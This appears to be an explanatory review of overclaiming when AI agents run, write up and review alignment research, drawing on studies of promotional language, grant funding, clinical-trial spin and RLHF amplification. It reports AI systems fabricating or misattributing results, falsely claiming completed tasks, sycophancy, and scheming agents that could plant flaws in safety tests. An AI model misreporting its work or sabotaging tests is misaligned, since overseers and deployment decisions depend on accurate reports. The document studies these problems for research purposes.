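# Overclaiming when AI systems write and evaluate alignment research

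## What overclaiming is and how AI now takes part in alignment research

An overclaim is a statement that is stronger, broader or more certain than the evidence supports. Overclaiming occurs in every science, but it has lately become a practical worry in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to find out whether they do. AI systems now run alignment experiments, write up the results and review papers, and AI companies draw on such research when they decide whether to release a model. If the write-ups overstate the results, the companies may believe that a model is safer than it is.

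The simplest claims in alignment research are about a method, for instance that a training procedure makes a model less deceptive. To test such a claim, researchers need a definition of deception that they can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, count a model as deceptive when, under pressure, it states something it knows to be false. They score this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, so their results also depend on the claim that the benchmarks measure honesty. A claim that a model is safe to deploy is harder to test, because researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system into a dangerous situation to see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty evaluations and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment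 Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, call these alignment proxies. Someone must then judge how well a good score on a proxy predicts what the model will do in the real world, and that judgement can be wrong even when the experiment was flawless.

### One result, written five ways

Suppose a team trains a small language model with a new method meant to reduce deception. The model gives deceptive answers to 30% of 200 test questions before the training and 24% after it. The team runs the training once, with one random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Another seed would have produced a slightly different model and a different score. The team also records a score of 11% for the trained model on the questions used in training.

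| Kind of statement | Sentence in the write-up |
|---|---|
| Accurate | "In one small model, trained with one seed, deceptive answers fell from 30% to 24% on 200 test questions." |
| Promotional but accurate | "In one small model, trained with one seed, our exciting method lowered deceptive answers from 30% to 24% on 200 test questions." |
| Overclaim | "Our method reliably makes language models honest." |
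| Misattributed number | "In one small model, deceptive answers on the test questions fell from 30% to 11%." |
| Fabrication | "Over five seeds, deceptive answers fell from 30% to 24% on average." |

The word "exciting" is promotional language, or hype. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, count an adjective as promotional if a reader could delete it, or replace it with a neutral one, without changing the information in the sentence. By that test, the promotional sentence makes the same claim as the accurate one. "Novel" is harder to classify because it can also mean that nobody has done this before, which is a claim that needs evidence.

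The overclaim exaggerates the result in four ways. "Reliably" implies more certainty than a single run can give. "Language models" stretches the scope from one small model to all of them. "Honest" inflates the size of the effect, since deceptive answers fell only from 60 to 48, which could be luck, and the model still deceives in nearly a quarter of its answers. "Makes" asserts a cause, but the team never trained a comparison model on ordinary data, so some of the drop may come from extra training of any kind rather than the new method. The team would also have overclaimed completeness if it had planned three tests, finished one and called the result a full evaluation. Overclaiming completeness becomes fabrication when the write-up describes work that nobody did. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks agents to carry out and write up open research problems,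 reports that such claims are common in papers by AI agents.

These dimensions can change independently, even in opposite directions. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a study that found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting among adolescents. In the public report, "fathers" became "parents", "adolescents" became "kids", and the conversations became a cause of eating disorders. But the report said only that such talk "could" have this effect, so it was broader and more causal than the study but less certain. Wührl and colleagues had annotators compare some 800 findings with the versions in news articles and tweets. The public version was more general in 49% of pairs and described a different causal relation in 54%. The annotators often disagreed, which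 makes the percentages rough and shows that even readers with a degree in the subject find it hard to say how strong a scientific sentence is.

Scope is probably the easiest dimension of a claim to stretch without noticing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI systems, put the share of papers whose conclusions concern "AI" as a class at 52.5%, in a sample of 231. Whether a given paper overclaims depends on which systems were tested, but a conclusion about AI in general would need evidence from a wide range of them.

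Most overclaims are a matter of degree. For this reason, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, score overstatement on a scale from 0 to 1, and they note that overstated claims are rarely outright false. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses a coarser test that suits everyday reading. A claim is overstated when the results support only a weaker or narrower version of it, and contradicted when they point the other way. Under this test, an opinion the authors repeat elsewhere in the paper does not count as evidence.

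Alignment researchers have narrowed their own claims in this way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first posted their study on Anthropic's alignment blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version describes the same ten failures and the same comparison with 28 human researchers, but its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". In the text, "an objective benchmark" became "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The original summary already limited the conclusion to well-characterized failures, so the revision mostly made the title match the rest of the post.

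### True numbers that mislead

A write-up can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the invented team had meant to judge its method by a held-out test, a set of questions kept aside until the end, and the score on that test did not change. If the abstract leads with the drop to 24% and the held-out result is in an appendix, the team has engaged in spin. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and describes it as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results so that readers see them more favourably. In a typical case, a clinical trial fails on its main outcome and the report emphasises a secondary one. Some of the definitions in the review also cover unjustified causal wording and excessive extrapolation, so spin and overclaiming overlap.

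Selective reporting starts earlier, with the choice of which run to write up. The team might have tried twenty versions of its method and reported only the best. Even if no version had any effect and the scores varied around 30% only because each came from a sample of 200 answers, the best of the twenty would average about 24%. The reported number would be real and the accurate sentence in the table would still be true, but the result would be worthless as evidence that the method works. This matters more for AI agents than for most human teams, because an agent can run twenty versions overnight.

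In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) use "misattribution" for a value that an agent did produce but reports for a different experiment, metric or run, such as a standard deviation given as a mean. The 11% in the table is an example. Anyone who searched the team's files for that number would find it, and might conclude that it was reported correctly. Misattribution is not always an overclaim, because it can also make a result look worse than it was.

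Fabrication means that the reported result or experiment never existed, like the four extra seeds in the table. It can be hard to prove because, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn, a number missing from an agent's files may come from a calculation that the agent made and did not save. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, but a finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. This test suits people, but it is often unclear how anyone would apply it to an AI agent, and studies of agent-written papers mostly check whether the work took place instead.

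### From experiment to decision

Before an alignment result affects anyone, someone runs an experiment, writes it up, and has it reviewed, and someone else uses it in a decision. AI systems now take part in all four steps.

The experiments are run by research agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line, files and web search. Software runs each command the model writes and returns the output, and the model then chooses the next command, sometimes for hours or days. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, an agent receives a published paper, its code and data, and a scientist's proposed direction for follow-up work. It submits a new paper, the code behind it and the logs of what it ran. The code, logs and result files make up the execution record, which is needed to check the paper against the work. In alignment research, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*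 (2026) describes copies of its Claude model that proposed, ran and analysed experiments on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic has since had one Claude model do alignment training on an early version of a more capable one.

The same agents usually write the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that develops an idea, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and then reviews it. One of its manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold for a conference workshop, which has a lower standard than the conference itself.

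How these models write depends in part on how developers trained them. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model has no information about the truth beyond those human choices, so if people tend to pick a confident answer over a more accurate, hedged one, the reward model will learn that preference too. Developers also train models on tasks with automatic checks, such as code that must pass a test, but few such checks exist for the wording of a conclusion.

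Peer review is under strain because submissions have grown so quickly. The main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026). An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a paper with instructions and returns scores and comments, or answers to a checklist. It costs little, and it can be used to compare research systems as well as to screen papers. The developers of The AI Scientist, for example, used an automated reviewer to find out which versions of their system wrote better papers. The errors an AI reviewer can catch depend on the material it receives. With the paper alone, it can detect that a conclusion goes beyond the results in the tables, but it cannot check whether the tables match the experimental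 runs. Lee and colleagues also gave their AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the code and logs, and had it answer specific questions about each submission, including whether the submission's numbers trace back to the logs.

Human experts still review some of this work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents wrote papers on questions taken from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who had written those submissions judged the results. Few agent-written papers will be reviewed by people who know the problem that well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the people who act on an agent's report often never see the code or logs behind it.

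Alignment research ultimately informs the decision whether to deploy a model. Bowkis and colleagues call the document or judgement that informs this decision an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. In the early stage of automation they describe, agents run experiments and build tests while humans set the goals and put the assessment together. Later, agents would assemble more of the assessment, and humans would read it much as a funding body reads the results of research it has funded. Some of the work that feeds these assessments already involves AI. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that agents were assisting with alignment audits of models such as Claude 4.

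A claim can grow at each of these steps. In the invented case, the results file records a drop to 24% in one small model with one seed. The abstract might describe this as "reduces deception". A reviewer's summary shortens that to "an effective mitigation", and a safety assessment that draws on forty papers lists deception as dealt with. Each change is small, and nobody after the first step had much reason to open the results file. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, calls this claim drift, the move from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it does not. Li recommends gathering more evidence, weakening the claim or narrowing its scope. Li also recommends that every output name the stronger claim that remains unsupported. The invented team would then add a sentence to the abstract saying that the experiment does not show that the method works on other models.

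### Overclaiming without sabotage

An AI system might also damage alignment research on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such an agent could, for example, plant a flaw in a safety test so that a misaligned successor passes. They set scheming aside and argue that safety assessments could be badly misleading without it. Their argument concerns what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies for a much larger one. If people approve of wrong answers on such tasks, training on their approval teaches a model to give those answers, and reviewers with the same flawed judgement will accept them. This argument is based on how training works, and the paper contains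 no experiment showing how often the problem occurs in alignment research.

A model without a hidden objective can still make statements that its own record shows to be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Such false claims are worse than loose wording, but they don't require the model to plan anything beyond ending the task with an answer that looks good.

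Sabotage and overclaiming require different evidence. An investigator can identify an overclaim just by comparing the claim with the execution record, and the result is the same whether the writer was careless or hostile. To establish sabotage, the investigator has to learn something about the system's aims, which nobody can determine from a paper.

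## Promotional language in science and whether reviewers reward it

Language models learned to write about science from human-written texts, and scientists have long praised their own work in print. If reviewers favour papers and proposals that do this, the habit will spread among both human and AI writers. Most of the evidence comes from counts of adjectives, because software can count them in millions of abstracts. The counts leave little doubt that promotional language has become more common. It is harder to establish whether reviewers reward it, and counting adjectives cannot distinguish an excited but accurate abstract from a false one.

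### How researchers count hype

Most recent counts of promotional language use a list of 139 adjectives that Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) published in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*. They started with 901,717 abstracts of projects funded between 1985 and 2020 by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American health research. They used software to identify every adjective and compare its frequency in 1985 and 2020. For 1,888 adjectives, the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

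A linguist and a biomedical researcher then removed the technical terms and read sentences in which applicants had used the remaining adjectives in 2020, often 500 or more sentences for a single word. They applied the deletion test from the previous section to each sentence. For example, "crucial" can be deleted from "of crucial importance". They listed an adjective as promotional if more than 30% of the uses they read were promotional. The listed adjectives describe the novelty of the work ("groundbreaking") and its importance ("paramount"), as well as the methods ("rigorous"), the team ("stellar") and the problem ("dire").

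The software counts every use of a listed adjective, but because of the 30% threshold, well over half of those uses may be neutral. When Millar and colleagues later applied the list to journal papers, they noticed that "significant" usually refers to statistical significance there, whereas grant applicants mostly use it to mean "important". The list also favours words that were becoming more common, because its compilers judged each adjective by how applicants used it in 2020. A word that was used to promote research in 1985 but had since gone out of fashion had little chance of qualifying.

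### The growth of promotional language

The frequency of listed hype words in NIH abstracts roughly doubled, from about 6,000 per million words in 1985 to 13,000 in 2020, according to *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Applicants did not use more adjectives overall, so the share of adjectives that were hype rose from about one in 17 to one in eight. The share of abstracts with at least one listed word rose from 72% to 97%, and "novel" alone appeared in 36% of abstracts in 2020.

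*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a much bigger figure, a rise of over 1300% in the number of promotional words per million. This seems to overstate the increase, because the figure is an average of the individual words' percentage rises, and rare words dominate such an average. "Sustainable" occurred once in the 1985 abstracts, so its later popularity counts as a rise of more than 25,000%.

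Some of the growth in promotional language may be harmless. Strong words lose their force when people use them very often, a process linguists call semantic bleaching. Millar and colleagues suggest that "novel" and "critical" are coming to mean little more than "new" and "important", though "important" became rarer in the NIH abstracts. Readers used to the stronger words will discount them, and an applicant who leaves them out may look unsure of the project.

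The funder also contributed to this language. The NIH tells reviewers to score a project's significance and innovation, and applicants repeat the words they are given. A follow-up study by the same researchers, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), examined the agency's calls for applications. All but one of the 139 adjectives occur in the calls, and their trends there resemble those in the applications. In one 2020 call, the NIH asked applicants how they would keep up "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research".

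In 2,394,480 abstracts of journal papers from NIH-funded projects, 133 of the 139 adjectives also became more frequent between 1985 and 2020. Millar and colleagues think that researchers reuse the wording of a successful application in the paper, which is plausible, since an application takes weeks to write and describes the same work. Their evidence is that, for most of the words, yearly frequencies in applications and papers are correlated. However, any two series that rise for 35 years will be correlated. Millar and colleagues also compared applications with papers from the same year, although a paper usually appears some years after its application. The wording may have spread from applications to papers, or both may have followed a fashion.

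An older count with a different word list also found a rise in positive language. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) chose 25 positive words, including "amazing", "robust" and "unprecedented", and searched for them in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. The share of records containing at least one of these words rose nearly ninefold, from about 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. Negative words such as "disappointing" rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, and neutral words did not rise. (Their neutral list includes "significant", which shows how much the results depend on who chooses the words.) The same positive words became only 46% more frequent in published books, so scientists were not just following a general change in language. Vinkers and colleagues suspect that pressure to publish drove the change, but they cannot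 rule out that science improved and deserved the praise.

The size of the rise varies by field. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* applied the NIH list of 139 adjectives to 112,916 abstracts and found that the average number of listed adjectives per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6 between 1985 and 2020. Only 87 of the 139 became more frequent, compared with 130 in the NIH applications. One would expect a smaller rise in orthopaedics, since its abstracts were not used to choose the words.

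In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted promotional words in abstracts from NeurIPS, a conference in machine learning, the field closest to alignment research. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and preprints from other fields showed a slower rise. Rangarajan and Krishnan describe such words as overstating certainty, scope or significance beyond the evidence, but they had no way to check the evidence behind 24,772 papers. Their categories come from the NIH list, which includes "robust", "efficient", "scalable", "accurate" and "deeper". In machine learning these words are often plain descriptions of a model, so the count also goes up if more people work on robustness.

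AI writing tools probably explain part of the most recent growth in promotional language. Words typical of language models more than doubled in preprint abstracts between 2015 and 2025, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). But most of the rise in biomedicine came before these tools existed.

### Promotional words and grant decisions

Testing whether reviewers reward hype requires rejected applications as well as funded ones, and funders seldom release the rejected ones. The 901,717 NIH abstracts all come from funded projects, so they can't be used to test this. Qiu and colleagues obtained the full text of 11,535 applications, both funded and rejected. Researchers at Northwestern University had sent 2,439 of them to the NIH, and the other 9,096 went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research.

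For each application, Qiu and colleagues calculated the percentage of words that came from the list of 139. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) change with one factor while holding others constant. The other factors included the applicant's gender, publications, citations and earlier grants, and the year. The odds ratio was 1.51 for the NIH (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.11) and 1.47 for the Novo Nordisk Foundation (1.25 to 1.71).

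An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If a funder accepts 20% of applications, which is close to the rate in both samples, the odds of success are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.51 gives odds of about 0.38, which correspond to a probability of 0.38 / 1.38, or about 27%. So odds that are 51% higher mean a chance of funding that is about seven percentage points higher. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead of 1.51 gives a chance of funding of 22% or 35%.

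The odds ratio of 1.51 also describes a large change in wording. It compares applications whose shares of promotional words differ by one percentage point, such as 1% and 2% of the text. The average share in these data was about 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so an average applicant would have to double the number of promotional words to move that far. The regression assumes that the log odds rise linearly with the share, so an increase of 0.4 points corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.51 to the power of 0.4, or about 1.18.

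| Difference in the share of promotional words | Extra promotional words in an application of 5,000 words | Estimated chance of funding, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 points (the gap between the average funded and the average rejected NIH application) | 2 | 20.3% |
| 0.4 points (one standard deviation) | 20 | 22.8% |
| 1 point | 50 | 27.4% |

The gap in the top row is small enough to raise doubts about whether reviewers respond to promotional words at all. These words made up an average of 0.93% of funded NIH applications and 0.89% of rejected ones. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the figures were 1.02% and 0.98%. Applications to the foundation ran to about 2,800 words, so a typical funded application contained about one more promotional word than a typical rejected one, a difference reviewers would probably not notice. But when Qiu and colleagues sorted the foundation's applications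 into twenty groups by their share of promotional words, the estimated chance of funding rose from 14% in the lowest group to 22% in the highest. The applicant's record and previous grants still accounted for most of the variation the model explained.

Peng and colleagues report a very similar result. In 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding. They also found an association between promotional words and funding in 3,210 applications to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. The increase reported in their abstract, up to a doubling of the probability of funding, is consistent with their model but compares applications with hardly any promotional words to the few with the most. The two papers are closer to one study than to two, because they share four authors and use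 applications to the same foundation from the same years, 2015 to 2022. Some separate support comes from a study by Van den Besselaar and Mom, cited by Millar and colleagues, which compared successful and unsuccessful applications by European researchers and found that those expressing more confidence did better.

### Other explanations for the link

These findings don't show that adding promotional words would help an applicant win a grant. Qiu and colleagues controlled for the applicant's record but had no measure of how good the proposed project was, and they make no causal claim. People with a strong idea may write about it with more enthusiasm. Applicants whose project fits a funder's call will tend to use its vocabulary, which at the NIH includes many words from the list, and reviewers may reward the fit. Some applicants also get help from a university grants office, which could improve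 both the tone and the rest of the proposal.

Peng and colleagues tested whether promotional words go with better ideas. They scored the novelty of each application to the Novo Nordisk Foundation from its reference list, giving higher scores to applications that cited combinations of earlier work rarely cited together. Applications scored 1.4 points higher for each additional percentage point of promotional words. The median score was about 8, and a typical application scored about 6 points above or below it, so even a doubling of promotional words was only a weak sign of a particular application's novelty. The link is weaker in journal papers. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, used a similar novelty score and found correlations of only 0.05 and 0.02 with their two measures of promotional language, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

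In Peng and colleagues' data, the novelty score had no significant relation to funding. This somewhat weakens the most innocent explanation for why reviewers favoured applications with more promotional words, which is that reviewers reward novelty and the words help them see it. The score is crude, though, and reviewers may care about a kind of novelty that doesn't show in a reference list.

Funded proposals with more promotional words also tended to produce papers in journals with higher impact factors. The average impact factor was 8.6 when promotional words made up 2% of the proposal, compared with 6.9 when they made up 1%. An impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive, so it describes the journal and not the paper. Researchers who write persuasive proposals may also be good at persuading prestigious journals to accept their manuscripts. Vinkers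 and colleagues' count is some evidence against this explanation, because only 8.9% of abstracts in the high-impact journals they looked at contained a positive word, compared with 17.5% across PubMed. The result may therefore reflect some real difference in quality, but nobody has shown how large that difference is.

Peng and colleagues also ran what they call a computer-assisted experiment. They replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms (such as "specific" for "unique") and had a language model trained on scientific text rate how positive the sentences sounded. With all the promotional words replaced, the model rated about nine in ten of the applications to the two US agencies less positive. This shows little more than that promotional words sound positive, and no reviewer took part. When the regression included both the positivity rating and the share of promotional words, only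 the share predicted funding, which counts against the idea that the words work by creating a good impression. Either the model is poor at measuring the impression reviewers get, or something else connects the words with funding.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning reviewers to score the same proposals with or without the promotional words. Both papers call for causal research, but neither cites a trial of this kind.

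### Journals and conferences

Reviewers of papers can see the results, and there is less evidence that they reward promotional language. In 2023, Millar and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that hype in research reports affects how readers evaluate them. Two larger studies have appeared since.

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, studied 8,485 submissions to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, including rejected ones. Their method, unlike word counts, allows for the fact that strong results justify strong language. A language model extracted the methods and results from each paper and used them to write thirty new abstracts, in styles ranging from very cautious to visionary. A model then compared the original abstract with each of the thirty and chose the one that made stronger claims. An abstract that won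 most of its comparisons received a high score for rhetorical strength. Because all the abstracts in a comparison described the same results, the score reflects how the work was presented, not how good the results were. In a sample of the comparisons, the majority view of human readers with computer science degrees matched the model's choice 88% of the time.

Rhetorical strength had no relation to the reviewers' scores. The correlation was −0.015, and with thousands of papers even a weak positive link would have been detectable. After publication, however, stronger rhetoric was associated with more attention. Among papers with equal review scores in the same subfield and year, one more point of rhetorical strength, on a scale from about −5 to 5, was associated with 24 more citations and more media coverage. One more point in the average review score was associated with about 89 more citations.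 Qiu, Chen and Li suggest that reviewers read the whole paper while a wider audience often reads only the abstract. The results fit that explanation, but the link with citations, like the link with grants, is observational, and some authors may both write bold abstracts and promote their papers harder.

Yang and Zhang studied 15,328 papers published in *Nature Communications* between 2016 and 2021, along with the reviewers' comments. They used a language model to find sentences in which authors promoted their contribution, scored the reviewers' remarks about novelty, and divided the papers into thirds by the novelty of their reference lists. In the most novel third, more promotion went with modestly better remarks about novelty. There was no detectable link in the other two thirds. Yang and Zhang nevertheless conclude that excessive promotion "backfires" for less novel papers and lowers their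 ratings. Their regression doesn't support this, since both estimates for the least novel third are slightly positive and neither is statistically significant.

Even the positive finding has another possible explanation. Each paper's score adds up the reviewers' sentences about novelty, with two points for praise, one for a neutral remark and minus one for criticism. Frequent mentions of novelty in an introduction may lead reviewers to discuss novelty more, and that alone would raise the score. The full model explained only about 1% of the variation. Because the journal accepted every paper in the sample, the study can't show whether promotional language helps a manuscript get accepted.

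Yang and Zhang also report that, for moderately novel papers, promotional wording was associated with more disagreement among reviewers. They suggest that reviewers rely on the wording when the evidence is ambiguous. Qiu, Chen and Li looked for a similar effect at ICLR and found none.

The evidence that reviewers reward promotional language is therefore stronger for grants than for papers, though it is correlational. The difference makes sense because an application describes work that nobody has done, so reviewers have to rely on the applicant's account of its promise, while a paper contains results that they can check against the claims. Peng and colleagues warn that their findings may apply only to grants. All these studies concern human reviewers, and AI reviewers may respond differently to exaggeration.

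### Spin in clinical trials

Every study so far measured tone, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In the invented example of the deception-reducing method, "Our method reliably makes language models honest" is a serious overclaim but contains none of the 139 listed words. A reviewer who penalised those words would miss it and mark down the accurate sentence about "our exciting method", which contains one of them.

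Measuring overclaiming itself requires comparing each claim with the results behind it. Medical researchers can do this fairly reliably for clinical trials, because a trial normally names its primary outcome, the one result used to judge whether the treatment worked. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 616 trial reports from December 2006. In 72 of them, the primary outcome was clearly identified and showed no statistically significant effect, so presenting the treatment as a success on that outcome would not have been justified.

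Two readers checked each of the 72 reports for spin. They found it in 58% of the abstracts' conclusions, 50% of the main-text conclusions, and 18% of the titles. In nearly a quarter of the abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. The difference between abstract and main text is modest but unfortunate, since many people read only the abstract.

These rates come from failed trials, where the temptation to spin the results is greatest, so they don't apply to published research in general. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a recent study of blood cancer trials, supports the link between failure and spin. It found that spin was common and that a missed primary outcome was the only factor that independently predicted it, though the size of the effect was very uncertain. Papers that claim success also overstate their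 results. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* found that about a third of the articles it examined overstated the treatment's effectiveness in the conclusion of the abstract.

Spin can change what expert readers believe. *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, in The ASCO Post, describes a randomised experiment by Boutron and colleagues with 300 clinicians. The clinicians had written, run or reviewed trials, so they were the kind of people journals ask for reviews. Each read the abstract of a cancer trial that had missed its primary outcome, with half randomly assigned a version with spin and half a version without. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial, by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect may be close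 to zero. The same readers also rated the trial as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem with the report and still thought better of the treatment.

The effect looks larger in news stories. *Spin happens*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, summarises three randomised experiments with 300 participants each. Participants read either a published story with spin or a version rewritten without it, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help. For stories about preclinical research, which comes before any trial in patients, the average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without. For stories about early clinical trials, it was 7.6 with spin and 5.8 without.

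These experiments show an effect on belief, which the grant studies could not do. But spin changes which results the reader sees as well as the adjectives, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether "groundbreaking" on its own would have any effect. Millar and colleagues, who cite the experiment with clinicians, still considered it an open question in 2022 whether hype changes how readers interpret research.

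The 72 reports with failed outcomes had already appeared in medical journals, so peer review often does not remove spin before publication. Millar and colleagues point to two studies of the problem. In 2016 Lazarus and colleagues found that reviewers identified spin in manuscripts but had limited influence on the conclusions of the abstracts. In 2021 Ghannad and colleagues published a randomised trial of an editorial intervention meant to reduce spin in abstract conclusions, and found that the intervention had no significant effect.

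## How training on human feedback can reward overclaiming

Spin can lead experienced clinicians to think more highly of a treatment that failed its trial. The people who compare answers for AI developers may respond to spin in the same way, and their choices shape what a model learns to write. Training on human feedback (RLHF) could turn these raters' mild preference for bold claims into a strong habit in the model. The mathematics behind this is fairly simple, and researchers have produced similar effects in small models, but they used shopping advice, reading tests and trivia questions rather than alignment papers. Other parts of a model's training could also produce the same habit.

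### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose a developer is training a model to write up experiments, and the model produces two summaries of the invented deception study. One is accurate, and the other announces a method that "reliably makes language models honest". A rater picks the summary that seems better, without opening the results files or giving a reason.

The reward model converts many such choices into a score for each summary. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers the overstated summary depends only on the gap between its score and the score of the accurate one:

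chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

If two summaries have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being picked. If one scores 0.5 higher, its chance is about 62%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. So if raters pick the overstated summary 62% of the time, its score will end up about 0.5 higher than the other summary's, given enough comparisons.

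The developer then trains the language model to write summaries that score well. Chasing the score alone could push the model towards odd text that the reward model has never seen and can't score sensibly, so the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller β allows more movement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with the known result of ideal training, in which each output's new probability is proportional to this product (they use β for the inverse of the β here):

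original probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the original model overstates 20% of its summaries, and the overstated ones are otherwise as good as the rest. Training multiplies the odds of an overstated summary, initially 0.25, by exp(0.5 / β). With β at 0.25, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the overstated share rises to 65%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 148 and the share rises to 97%. The model then writes an accurate summary only about 3% of the time, although raters preferred the accurate summary in 38% of comparisons.

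| Overstated share before training | How often raters prefer the overstated summary | Share after training, β = 0.25 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 65% | 97% |
| 20% | 52.4% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 45% | 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 62% | 7% | 60% |

Training magnifies a preference for accuracy as readily as a preference for overclaiming. If raters choose the overstated summary only 45% of the time, overclaims become rare. The result also depends on how often the model overclaims before training, because this kind of training can only make what the model already writes more or less common. If the model never overstated its results, raters would have no overclaims to reward.

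Real training only approximates this ideal, and real summaries differ in many ways besides boldness. A developer can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. If the summaries differ only in whether they overstate, the selected summary is an overclaim whenever at least one candidate is. If the model overclaims in 20% of its summaries and writes 16 candidates, that happens 97% of the time.

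Raters will also react differently to different overclaims. Suppose nine in ten overstated summaries are subtle, and raters prefer them to an accurate summary 60% of the time. The other tenth are so blatant that 99% of raters reject them, which pulls the average score of overstated summaries below that of accurate ones. Even so, with β at 0.25, the share of overclaims would grow from 20% to 53%, because training would remove the blatant ones and multiply the subtle ones. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the average score predicts the effect of weak training, while the effect of strong training can depend on the highest-scoring outputs.

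They also checked whether real reward models have this gap, using sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Selecting answers by reward model score can therefore reduce a fault on most questions while increasing it on a large minority.

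### Raters need not like the overclaim itself

The raters in the worked example favored overstatement. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF can also amplify a trait raters don't favor, if it tends to accompany one they do. They built a model to answer prompts containing "can you" in two ways, with good answers that mentioned the word "AI" and poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.

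When two answers had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model had learned from comparisons in which the better answer usually contained the word, and in new pairs with similar content it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. The average gap in score was 0.61, close to the 0.5 in the worked example. After training, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. Picking the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The effect disappeared when Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word equally good.

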